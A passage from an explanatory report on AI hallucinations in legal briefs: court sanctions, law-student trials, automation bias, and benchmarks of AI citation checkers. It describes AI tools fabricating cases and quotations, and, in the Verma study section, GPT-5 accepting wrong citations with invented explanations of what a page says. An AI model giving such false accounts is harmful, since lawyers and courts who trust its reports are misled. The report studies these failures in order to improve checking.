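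The lack of penalties would matter less if someone reliably caught these errors. Grassley pointed out that both federal cases involved sophisticated parties with the money and legal talent to challenge the orders. He feared that if a poor or self-represented litigant had received such an order, "the truth may never have come to light". Losing parties have a strong reason to look up the cases in an order, but many can't afford a research subscription or an appeal, and without an appeal, no appeal court will see the order.

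Nobody knows how many such orders have gone unnoticed. The Administrative Office told Grassley that it had heard of judges acting over suspected AI use in court filings but did not track these incidents nationally. Its sanctions statistics cover only lawyers in bankruptcy cases, so they would not include a judge's order.

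## When professionals do check, what do they miss?

Lawyers can miss a false citation because they never opened the cited case, or because they read it and misjudged it. Most of the sanctioned lawyers whose conduct is on record never opened the case, so they failed through lack of effort. We can learn much less from these records about lawyers' ability to judge a case correctly, because when a lawyer reads a decision and misdescribes it, the result looks like a weak argument, and the judge can reject it without asking how it came about.

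Effort is enough to expose an invented case, but recognising a misstated authority also takes judgment.

### What the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* found

The immigration case mentioned earlier, in which two lawyers blamed typing mistakes for fake cases, shows the difference. According to the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), Mike Sethi and William Rounds represented three people seeking asylum. At the lawyers' firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments in briefs. The firm banned AI and told the graduates to check their own citations. Sethi signed the briefs, but he and Rounds did "not normally vet citations" when they reviewed such drafts.

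Rounds discovered two non-existent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", while he was preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to let him correct them. The government's lawyers had answered the brief without flagging either one. The two briefs contained at least five other errors, which the judges identified themselves:

| Error | Number the court identified | Number in Sethi's request to correct |
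|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 2 | 2 |
| Quotation that is not in the cited decision | 3 | 0 |
| Real decision that does not support the point | 2 | 0 |

The lawyers reported only the errors that are easiest to find. The court found that both men had knowingly misled it about where the fake cases came from, so they may have noticed other errors and kept quiet. At the hearing, Rounds was able to say that one of the false quotations came from a different case.

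Their replacements for the two fakes were real cases, but these didn't support the brief either. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. He replaced it with *Udo v. Garland*, which mentions such reports once, describing those in an earlier case as having "little probative value". Rounds defended the choice by saying that Udo's family had given the wrong name for a hotel, but Udo had given it. The judges called this analysis "either grossly incompetent or knowingly deceptive". So when lawyers misdescribe a decision they have in front of them, the error doesn't show whether they lacked ability or honesty.

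The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months and imposed monetary sanctions. It said the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the brief.

### Why the court worries more about inaccuracies

The Ninth Circuit divides hallucinations into fabrications, which are cases or quotations that do not exist, and inaccuracies, in which an AI tool cites a real authority but misstates the law or the facts, or makes a claim the authority does not support. The court thinks inaccuracies "may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. It adds that they are common even in newer models that fabricate less.

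Some inaccuracies are easy to spot for anyone who opens the case. Sethi's reply brief cited *Singh v. Gonzales* for the rule that small translation errors do not undermine an asylum seeker's credibility. *Singh* concerns a late request to reopen a case and does not discuss that rule. Other inaccuracies, the court says, "may be difficult to distinguish from poor legal reasoning". Two competent readers can disagree when a decision supports a weaker version of the claim, or supports it only on different facts.

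Researchers who grade legal claims sometimes disagree. When a second expert regraded answers in the audit by Magesh and colleagues, Cohen's kappa was 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders had a written definition and time to read, which a lawyer on a deadline may not have. The two Princeton reviewers agreed more often, but they were grading misstatements from a test set designed to contain errors, and misstatements in real briefs are probably less clear-cut.

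The court gives no figures for how often either kind of error is caught, so its prediction is an informed guess. The LawDistrict analysis of Charlotin's database counts about 1,900 fabricated citations and about 940 misrepresentations of real cases, which seems to contradict the prediction, but the database includes only errors that someone caught. If courts caught half of all fabricated citations and a tenth of all misrepresentations, the true totals would be about 3,800 and 9,400. These rates are invented, but they show how misrepresentations could be more common even though fewer are recorded.

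One argument against the court's view is that lawyers have always stretched the meaning of cases, and the usual remedy is for the opponent to read the case and tell the judge what it really says. The opponent can do this with a misstated case because there is a text to read. But the remedy works only if the opponent opens the case, and the government's lawyers in *LNU* did not report even the two cited cases that don't exist.

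### Two percentages in the wrong order

The *LNU* order itself misstates a source. It cites the Stanford audit to show that inaccuracies are common, and reports that AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated in 17% and 33% of answers, "respectively". The audit found 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's tool. The order also calls the audit's questions "representative", although the researchers chose difficult ones.

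The order also contains two smaller errors. It correctly cites *Noland*, the California case with 21 invented quotations, several times as volume 114 of its reporter, but once as volume 336, which can't exist yet because a 2026 decision cited in the order is in volume 118. The order also says that the real cases closest to the two fakes have different years of publication, but its own account of the facts dates both "Eduardo" and *Udo* to 2022.

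Nothing suggests that AI caused these slips, and none of them affects the result. The lawyers broke the rules regardless of which company's tool hallucinated more. But the swapped percentages could mislead a law firm that used the order to choose between the two products.

Three judges issued this order as a warning to read every cited source, so its error is a fair example of what careful people overlook. A quick check would have missed the swapped figures because the study exists, the order cites its title and journal correctly, and a search of the study's text finds both 17% and 33%. Only someone who matched each number to its product would have noticed. *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reprinted the sentence the same day without a correction.

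The Stanford researchers made a similar slip. The June 2024 version of their paper gives the accuracy of Westlaw's tool as 42% in the introduction and 41% in the results. These examples show that careful readers miss small factual errors, but not how often.

### Law students with and without AI

Experiments can measure what people miss because the researchers know who used AI. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) is the best one on legal work, a randomized controlled trial with upper-level students at two American law schools. The students did six assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. For each assignment, the researchers randomly gave them one of two AI tools or none. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning model" that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and Vincent AI,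 a RAG tool from the legal research company vLex.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from the preprint, and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* adds the number of hallucinations in the work done without AI:

| | Improvement in quality (four of six assignments) | Time saved (five of six assignments) | Hallucinations in the submitted work |
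|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 8–15% | 14–37% | 3 |
| o1-preview | 10–28% | 12–28% | 11 |
| No AI | – | – | 4 |

The preprint had 127 students. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version, so the final counts may differ.

The hallucination counts are small. If all 127 students finished every assignment and each condition got a third of them, there were about 254 pieces of work per condition. That is one hallucination for every 85 pieces with Vincent AI (three in total), 64 without AI (four) and 23 with o1-preview (11). In its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex said its tool, Vincent AI, hallucinated "even less than human researchers", but the difference between three and four is no evidence of that. Even the gap between 11 and four is uncertain. If o1-preview and unaided students were equally likely to produce each error, a split at least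 that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

The counts also depend on both how often the tool hallucinated and how often the students caught it. Eleven hallucinations could remain because o1-preview made 110 and the students removed 99, or because it made 11 and they removed none. To measure how well the students checked, the researchers would need to know what each tool first showed them.

The AI tools mainly improved the clarity, organisation and professionalism of the work, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Law360 reports that Vincent AI made the work less accurate on one assignment. But o1-preview improved accuracy when students had to analyse a single document that the researchers supplied. This might be because the model had the whole text, or because the students could easily compare its answer with the document.

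The researchers, quoted by vLex, write that the AI-assisted work was easier to read and "largely free of typos, comma splices, and other distracting errors". A supervisor who sees sloppy writing may suspect sloppy research and look up some of the cited cases. If AI removes the typos but leaves the false statements, the supervisor loses that warning. The trial did not test whether supervisors use typos this way.

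### Students who knew they had to check

A second trial at the University of Minnesota is closer to the task of reviewing AI output. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz randomly varied AI access among about 100 second- and third-year law students. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and students who had used it in the initial stages later understood the legal principles just as well as those who had not.

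The results for revision were less encouraging. AI tended to improve weak first drafts and make strong ones worse, according to TaxProf Blog. Students who wrote strong drafts could presumably recognise a bad change, so they may have accepted suggestions without judging them carefully. But Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may also have affected the revision stage, and he advised lawyers to limit their use of AI when they are tired or close to a deadline.

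At the University of Wollongong in Australia, Armin Alimardani let law students use AI for an assignment. He told them why they had to verify its output and gave them feedback on their attempts to use it. His paper *Borderline disaster* reports that "a notable portion" still submitted fabricated or inaccurate AI-generated material. These students can't have been unaware of the risk, as many lawyers claimed to be.

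LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* calls the pattern "verification drift", in which people begin cautiously and then come to trust the polished answers. This is plausible, but the students may also have run out of time or decided that checking was not worth the trouble. In the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*, Alimardani says that many other educators may have overlooked plausible hallucinations too.

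All these participants were students, who had less experience than practising lawyers and did not risk a fine or suspension. No published experiment seems to have had lawyers or judges review AI-drafted briefs containing known errors. The Vals AI study included practising lawyers, but it asked them to answer research questions rather than check someone else's draft.

### Automation bias

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar problem outside law called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it on students in a simulated flight task. The students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events, and some also had a computer aid that announced the events. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally made mistakes.

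Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only about 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed instructions from it that the gauges contradicted.

The students with the aid seem to have paid less attention to the gauges because they expected the computer to warn them. They did not refuse to do the task, and the comparison group shows that almost anyone could read the gauges. If lawyers behave the same way, a capable and fairly conscientious lawyer could miss a fake case because an AI tool had already "checked" the brief.

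Extending the experiment's findings from gauges to citations is an inference, because the experiment did not involve lawyers or legal documents, but the inference fits some of the cases well. Wilkins asked Claude to correct its own invented quotations and filed the result without reading it. Feldman said he had run his brief through several AI tools, although the judge did not believe all of his account.

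Automation bias explains other cases poorly. The K&L Gates associate in *Lacey* did not know that AI had produced the citations in his colleague's outline, so he was trusting a person rather than a machine. The students in the experiment also had to watch the gauges continuously and respond in time, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation at any point before filing. If a lawyer never intended to look anything up, the failure has a simpler explanation.

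### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even people who check carefully may miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools such as hammers. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, because they had learned to expect no tool and gave up sooner. The researchers were interested in jobs such as screening luggage and reading medical scans, where targets are rare.

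Fabricated citations can be about as rare as the tools in the harder version of that test. The best GPT-4o model in the Princeton experiment fabricated 1.23% of its citations. At that rate, a lawyer would look up about 80 real cases for every fake one. After several briefs with no errors, checking starts to feel pointless.

Still, rarity probably matters little once a lawyer looks up a citation, because the database shows clearly whether the case exists. It should matter more for real cases that a filing misstates. A lawyer reading a 30-page decision to see whether it supports a sentence has to decide when to stop, as the volunteers did, and one who expects the citation to be fine will probably stop at the first passage that sounds right. Nobody appears to have tested this on cite-checking.

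Later research suggests that the effect may also be smaller when people can change their minds. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Lawyers can go back to a citation before they file, so they may also be able to correct hasty decisions, but this doesn't help if they never read the relevant passage.

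### How often did lawyers make these mistakes before AI?

To measure AI's effect, we need to know how many errors lawyers made without it. For fabricated citations, that number was probably close to zero, although the Princeton researchers gave no count.

There is little evidence on other errors. Liu and colleagues report that their software also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models existed. But their aim was to test the software, so they did not estimate how many errors a typical brief contained. The 2019 article that complained about misstated holdings did not measure how common they were either. No study seems to have taken a random sample of older briefs or court opinions, read every cited case and reported what share of the citations were false.

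Graders found four hallucinations in the work of law students who did not use AI, so people can produce false legal statements unaided. The Ninth Circuit likewise notes that lawyers "do not need cutting-edge technology to fabricate citations".

Without better data on how often briefs misstated cases before AI, it is hard to tell whether AI has made the problem worse. If 5% of citations in AI-assisted briefs misstated the case, that would be no change from an older rate of 5%, but five times an older rate of 1%. Either older rate is possible on the current evidence.

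### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have practising lawyers and judges' law clerks check a realistic draft brief, with full access to a legal database. The brief would contain about 40 citations, most of them correct, with a few planted errors such as fabricated citations, wrong pincites, altered quotations and misstated authorities. Some participants would instead get an unaltered brief from before 2022, which would show how often they raise false alarms and provide some of the missing baseline.

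The researchers would randomly vary three things:

- whether they tell the participant that a colleague or an AI system wrote the draft;
- whether the participant has three hours or as long as they like;
- whether the brief contains one error or ten.

The first comparison would test automation bias, the second time pressure and the third the effect of rarity. Software would record which decisions each participant opened and which pages they read. For every error that someone missed, the record would show what kind of failure it was:

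| What the participant did | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Never opened the cited decision | Lack of effort, or trust in the drafter |
| Opened the decision but stopped before the relevant passage | The participant gave up too early |
| Read the relevant passage and accepted the false claim | Lack of ability or a mistake in judgment |

If participants with unlimited time found nearly all the misstated authorities, the main problem would be lack of effort. But telling lawyers to read their cases would not be enough if many participants read the right page and still accepted the misstatement.

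Some of the test material already exists. Liu and colleagues planted errors of all five types in half of their 1,000 brief excerpts. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) provides 3,396 short claims about New York decisions, each labelled as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. AI models in that study had more trouble noticing missing support than contradiction, and the experiment could test whether lawyers do too. The researchers would have to plant far fewer errors than these datasets contain. About a quarter of the citations in the full Princeton dataset are false. A lawyer who found errors that often would quickly become suspicious, so the results would overstate how well lawyers check citations in ordinary work.

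Participants who know researchers are watching would probably also check more carefully than usual. A law firm could reduce this problem by planting errors in internal drafts, with its lawyers' general consent, and removing any that remained before filing.

Such an experiment would be expensive. With one planted error per brief, the researchers would need about 90 lawyers in each of two groups to detect a difference between missing 50% and missing 30% of the errors. If each lawyer spent 3 hours 20 minutes on the brief, that would be 600 hours of work. At the $575 an hour that the judge approved for MacMull in *Flycatcher*, the lawyers' time alone would cost $345,000 for just one of the three comparisons.

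## Can software do the checking?

Software can find most citations to cases that do not exist, and some of it is free and takes less than a minute. It is much less reliable at checking page numbers and judging whether a real case supports a claim. In published tests, AI checkers missed many of these errors and flagged many correct citations.

### From looking up a case to reading it

The simplest checker works in three steps:

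1. It extracts every citation from the draft, which is fairly easy because citations follow a regular format.
2. It looks up each volume, reporter and page number in a database such as CourtListener.
3. It compares the case name in the database with the name in the draft.

If a brief cites "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338", looking up the reporter citation leads to *Cinel v. Connick*, and comparing the case names exposes the error. The comparison must allow for abbreviations. One real brief cites "FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County", which CourtListener lists under "Fraternal Order of Police". A checker that requires an exact match would flag this correct citation, but one that is too tolerant would match different cases with similar names.

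CiteCheck AI, made by the company LawDroid, is a checker of this kind. A journalist tested it on the *Mata* brief for the LawNext article *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025). In about 50 seconds it flagged every invented case, because either it could not find the citation or the name did not match. These results came from a search of actual decisions, unlike ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz.

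A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. A law librarian writing for Slaw explains that older cases may be unreported and that courts may not have released new ones yet. She looks for other decisions that mention the case, and if she finds none, she asks the lawyer where the citation came from. This method becomes less reliable as fake cases spread, because judges' orders may mention them, as one did in *Shahid*.

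Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that the other errors can be found only with the text of the decision. Ordinary text search can find a quotation if it allows for changes that lawyers mark with brackets or ellipses. Pincites are harder to check. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check a citation to pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, it found the case and confirmed both quotations. But the free copy of the decision had no page numbers, and GPT-5 used up its 30 permitted steps without confirming the pages.

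Deciding whether a case supports a claim requires some understanding of the text, so newer checkers use language models. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes such a tool from Filevine, a legal software company. A brief had cited *Knight v. Baptist Hospital of Miami* to show that punishing similar employees differently is evidence of discrimination. The tool reported that the quoted sentence was not in the decision and that the court had found the employees were not in similar situations.

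### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems do all of this. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are chatbot answers from Dahl's study, most of them wrong.

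The researchers gave five language models 390 of the texts, first without tools and then with tools to search CourtListener and the web and to read decisions. With tools, a model could take up to 30 steps per text. After each step, it updated a written record of which citations, quotations and claims it had confirmed. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8 and similar tools.

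Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors:

| System | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision with tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
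| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is always closer to the lower of the two. The study's abstract gives only GPT-5's recall (0.844) and F1 (0.550), but its precision can be calculated from them as 0.550 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.408. This matches the full results and means that about six in ten of GPT-5's alarms were false.

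Tools helped every model find more errors, but they also led some models to raise more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9%, and its F1 fell too. Claude Code had the best F1 because it raised far fewer false alarms, although it missed more errors than GPT-5.

Recall also depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error | Number in the benchmark | How the researchers made it | GPT-5's recall | Claude Code's recall |
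|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | Random numbers and an invented reporter, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 189 | The name or number of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | An earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated authority | 416 | A holding with its meaning changed, or a chatbot's false statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

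GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases is encouraging, but the test was easier than checking real filings because the planted citations used reporters that do not exist. A model could reject them without looking anything up. Chatbots usually cite invented cases to real reporters, as with "Mack v. Anderson" in *Jordan*.

According to the paper's conclusion, misstated authorities were the hardest errors to detect, but five of the six systems did worse on pincites (citations to a specific page). Misstatements matter more, since a wrong page number rarely changes the outcome of a case.

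GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text, and the texts have about 3.5 citations each. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would need around 180 steps. In about 40% of the texts, GPT-5 wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup. Running out of steps caused 36.7% of the errors it missed, so it would probably catch more with a higher step limit.

### What happens when errors are rare?

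Errors are probably much rarer in real briefs than in the benchmark. A checker would therefore have fewer errors to find and more correct citations to flag by mistake, so its precision would be lower.

The benchmark results imply that GPT-5 raised about 40 false alarms per 100 correct citations, and Claude Code about six. These are estimates, because one citation can trigger several alarms. If recall and false alarm rates stay the same, precision changes like this:

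| Share of citations with an error | GPT-5's precision | Claude Code's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 citations contain ten errors. GPT-5 would find about eight of them and raise about 400 false alarms. Claude Code would find about six and raise 64 false alarms.

For a brief with 40 citations, that means about 16 false alarms from GPT-5. If each takes five minutes to resolve, the lawyer spends 80 minutes on them. Checking every quotation and pincite by hand would take three hours and 20 minutes, by the earlier estimate, so even an imprecise checker could save time.

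The greater danger is that lawyers may start dismissing alarms without opening the case, because only about one in 50 is real. A lawyer who ignored half of GPT-5's alarms would catch about 42% of the errors instead of 84%. None of these studies tested how lawyers respond to false alarms.

Separating the warnings by type would help. A warning that a case can't be found is quick to resolve and may prevent a sanction, so the lawyer should see it first. Warnings that a holding may not support a claim take longer to resolve and are more often debatable.

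### Can models judge a case when they have the text?

Missing page numbers made pincites hard to check in the Princeton test. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the models the text of the cited page and asking whether it supported the claim. The study used about 2,000 citations from federal court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some citations and changed only the page number in others.

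The models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases but far fewer of the wrong pages:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 77.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
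| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

Missing page numbers are only part of the problem. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong pincites in the Princeton benchmark, where it had to find the text itself, and only slightly more in Verma's court opinions, where it was given the page. The two tests use different material, so they are only roughly comparable. Some of the pages Verma labeled wrong may also have supported the claim by chance, since his legal analysts agreed with his labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

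About two thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed came with an invented explanation, which is more worrying than the misses themselves. In one example, Verma changed a citation so that it led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation was that the page explicitly stated the legal rule in question. A lawyer who read the explanation instead of the page would be misled by both the draft and the checker.

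In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page cited for a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page. Ordinary text search would have caught these errors, so a checker should search for the quoted words before using a language model.

Telling the models to check more strictly helped less, because they also flagged more correct citations. With stricter instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 73.2% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.8%, but it also flagged 19.5% of the correct citations, up from 13.1%.

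Demir and Canbaz got much better results on a different task. They gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The claims imitate the notes lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the claims were true, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter added something the decision did not mention. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and all but one of the others reached at least 90%.

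The top score may be slightly too high, because the researchers appear to have used the same Gemini model to write the claims. This task may also have been easier for the models than Verma's test, because many of the false claims changed something specific, such as reversing the outcome, whereas the page in Verma's test was often about the right topic.

The seven models together accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address, but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. They did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited. Missing information is harder to detect than a contradiction visible in the text, because a model has to search the whole decision without filling the gap from its own knowledge.

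Some of these errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". Many lawyers would consider that description fair, but the decision gave only the number of the statute for that offence, so the researchers counted the claim as unsupported, and most of the models got it wrong.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, for example by majority vote. Their figures offer little support for a simple vote among these seven models. On 4.65% of the claims, at least four models were wrong, while the best model alone was wrong on about 3%. Companies have released stronger models since these studies, so the figures may understate what software can do now.

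### Checkers on the market

Lawyers can already choose among many checking tools. Charlotin used his database to build one called PelAIkan, which was free for three documents a month in June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). ABA Journal lists CaseRead, free for texts of up to 50,000 characters, and CiteCheck AI, free for up to five documents. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that might not exist.

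Other products are designed to find subtler errors. BriefCatch gave a journalist an early look at its tool, RealityCheck, for Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a report for supervising partners that covers citations to evidence as well as to law. Judge Wingate's order cited declarations from people who may not exist, and a tool like this might have caught them if it works as the company says.

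There seems to be no independent test of these products' accuracy. A journalist's trial on the *Mata* brief shows that a tool can catch famous fake cases, but it doesn't show how often the tool misses a misstated holding or flags a correct citation. The Princeton benchmark is public, so vendors could run their products on it and publish the results.

Lawyers also need to run the check on the final version. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that a Maryland firm researched its cases on Westlaw, then used an AI system to edit the briefs. The AI system introduced false quotations, which a check before the editing could not have caught.

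### Could courts check every filing automatically?

No court appears to run such a system yet, but courts have a reason to want one. Judges told Bloomberg Government that fake citations take time away from more pressing work.

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* proposes that everyone who files a brief attach a copy of each cited case. The court's filing system would match the copies to the citations and reject the brief if any were missing. The article argues that an invented case has no text and so could never pass.

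Attached copies of cases can be fabricated too. In *Mata*, when Judge Castel demanded copies of the cases, Schwartz had ChatGPT write them. The court's system would therefore have to compare each attachment with a trusted copy, and a court that had trusted copies could look up the citations without the attachments.

Automatic rejection would also block accurate briefs if the court relied on a free database. CourtListener lacks about one citation in ten. If those gaps were spread evenly, about 99% of briefs with 40 citations would contain at least one that it lacked, and the system would reject them even if every citation was correct. It would be better to send the filer a list of the citations that the system could not find and ask for copies of only those decisions.

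### Would free access to case law help?

American court decisions are in the public domain, but free databases of them have gaps. Liu and colleagues argue that these gaps limit software as well as people who can't afford Westlaw. About 20% of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%.

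The better systems tried other ways to find a case. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, it searched the web and found a later federal court document that cited the case, much as the law librarian does. Claude Code often searched for the decision itself instead of its Westlaw number. Searching for the decision avoids false alarms but leaves the number unchecked. In *Bevins*, the clue was a wrong number that led to a different case.

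Liu and colleagues therefore recommend making all case law freely available. They are especially concerned about self-represented litigants, who may face large sanctions for errors they have no reliable way to find. They argue that if using AI responsibly requires a paid database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper.

Complete, free case law with official page numbers would help, but less than this argument suggests. By a rough calculation, GPT-5 raised about 400 false alarms in the Princeton test, and only 33 were for citations missing from CourtListener. Missing cases can also cause false alarms about their quotations and holdings, so they probably account for more than 33, but many of the false alarms must have had other causes.

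Free access has its limits in Canada too, where people still cite non-existent cases in court filings despite having free access to case law through CanLII. Some of them may not have known about CanLII, or that a chatbot can invent cases.

Free access to case law would help more when a filing misstates a real case, because a litigant needs the text to check it. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a self-represented litigant misdescribed some real cases. He reported one holding as the opposite of the actual outcome, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026). A lookup would have confirmed that the case existed, but he might have noticed the error if he had read the decision. He would still have needed a citator, which free case law would not provide, to learn whether a later court had overturned the case.

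## Do sanctions and court rules make lawyers check?

Free case law and better software help only the lawyers who use them. Courts try to make other lawyers check their citations by punishing those who file fake ones and by adding rules about what lawyers must do before filing. There is little good evidence that either works. Recorded cases of fake citations increased while penalties rose, but lawyers were also using AI more, and judges and opponents were probably looking harder for fakes.

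### The range of penalties

Some judges respond mildly, as in *Richburg*, where the court sent the lawyer on AI courses without fining him. But fines are common. In April 2025, Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, Bloomberg Government reported. By December, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic" about it.

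The largest sums usually come from fee awards, which make the lawyer pay for the time the other side spent on the filing with fabricated citations. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, the Alabama Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 of his opponent's fees and double the costs of the appeal, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026). The court also barred him from filing anything else there unless another lawyer co-signs it.

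A judge can also reject the brief, as Wilner did in *Lacey*, or remove the lawyer from the case. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to undo an order that removed a California lawyer from a case and made him pay fees. Courts suspended the lawyers in *Payne* and *LNU*. Many judges also refer lawyers to the state bar, which can take away their licence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces one referral, in which the judge "regrettably recommends" that the Alabama State Bar find Franklin Hollis Eaton Jr. incompetent to practise law. The most drastic response is judgment against the client, as in *Flycatcher*.

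### What the judge has to find

Federal judges in the United States can use several legal powers against a lawyer who files fake citations, and each has its own test:

| Legal basis | What the judge must find | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, when an opponent asks | The lawyer made no reasonable inquiry | A fine, the opponent's fees, or orders such as a reprimand |
| Rule 11, when the judge raises the matter | Bad faith in New York's federal courts; conduct "akin to contempt" in Alabama's | A fine payable to the court, or orders such as a reprimand |
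| Section 1927, a statute about lawyers who needlessly prolong a case | In New York, arguments with no basis, made in bad faith | The opponent's fees and costs |
| Inherent power, which courts have without any statute or rule | Bad faith, or conduct that amounts to it | Anything from a reprimand to judgment against the client |

The test for imposing Rule 11 sanctions is stricter when the judge acts without a motion from the other side, because the lawyer then doesn't get 21 days to withdraw the paper. The federal appeals court for New York therefore requires bad faith in such cases.

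The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia requires conduct "akin to contempt". Anna Manasco, a federal trial judge in Alabama, reads this as requiring very serious misconduct but not proof of what the lawyer was thinking, because the standard under Rule 11 is otherwise what a reasonable person would have done. On her reading, she could punish an extremely careless lawyer on her own initiative even if the lawyer sincerely believed that the cases were real. A New York judge would first have to find something like the conscious avoidance in *Mata*.

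### Johnson v. Dunn

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Butler Snow, a large law firm, defended Dunn at public expense. In May 2025 the firm filed two routine motions about the exchange of evidence, including one asking to question Johnson under oath. Johnson's lawyers told Judge Manasco that five of the citations seemed to be fabricated. She searched for them herself and found no matches.

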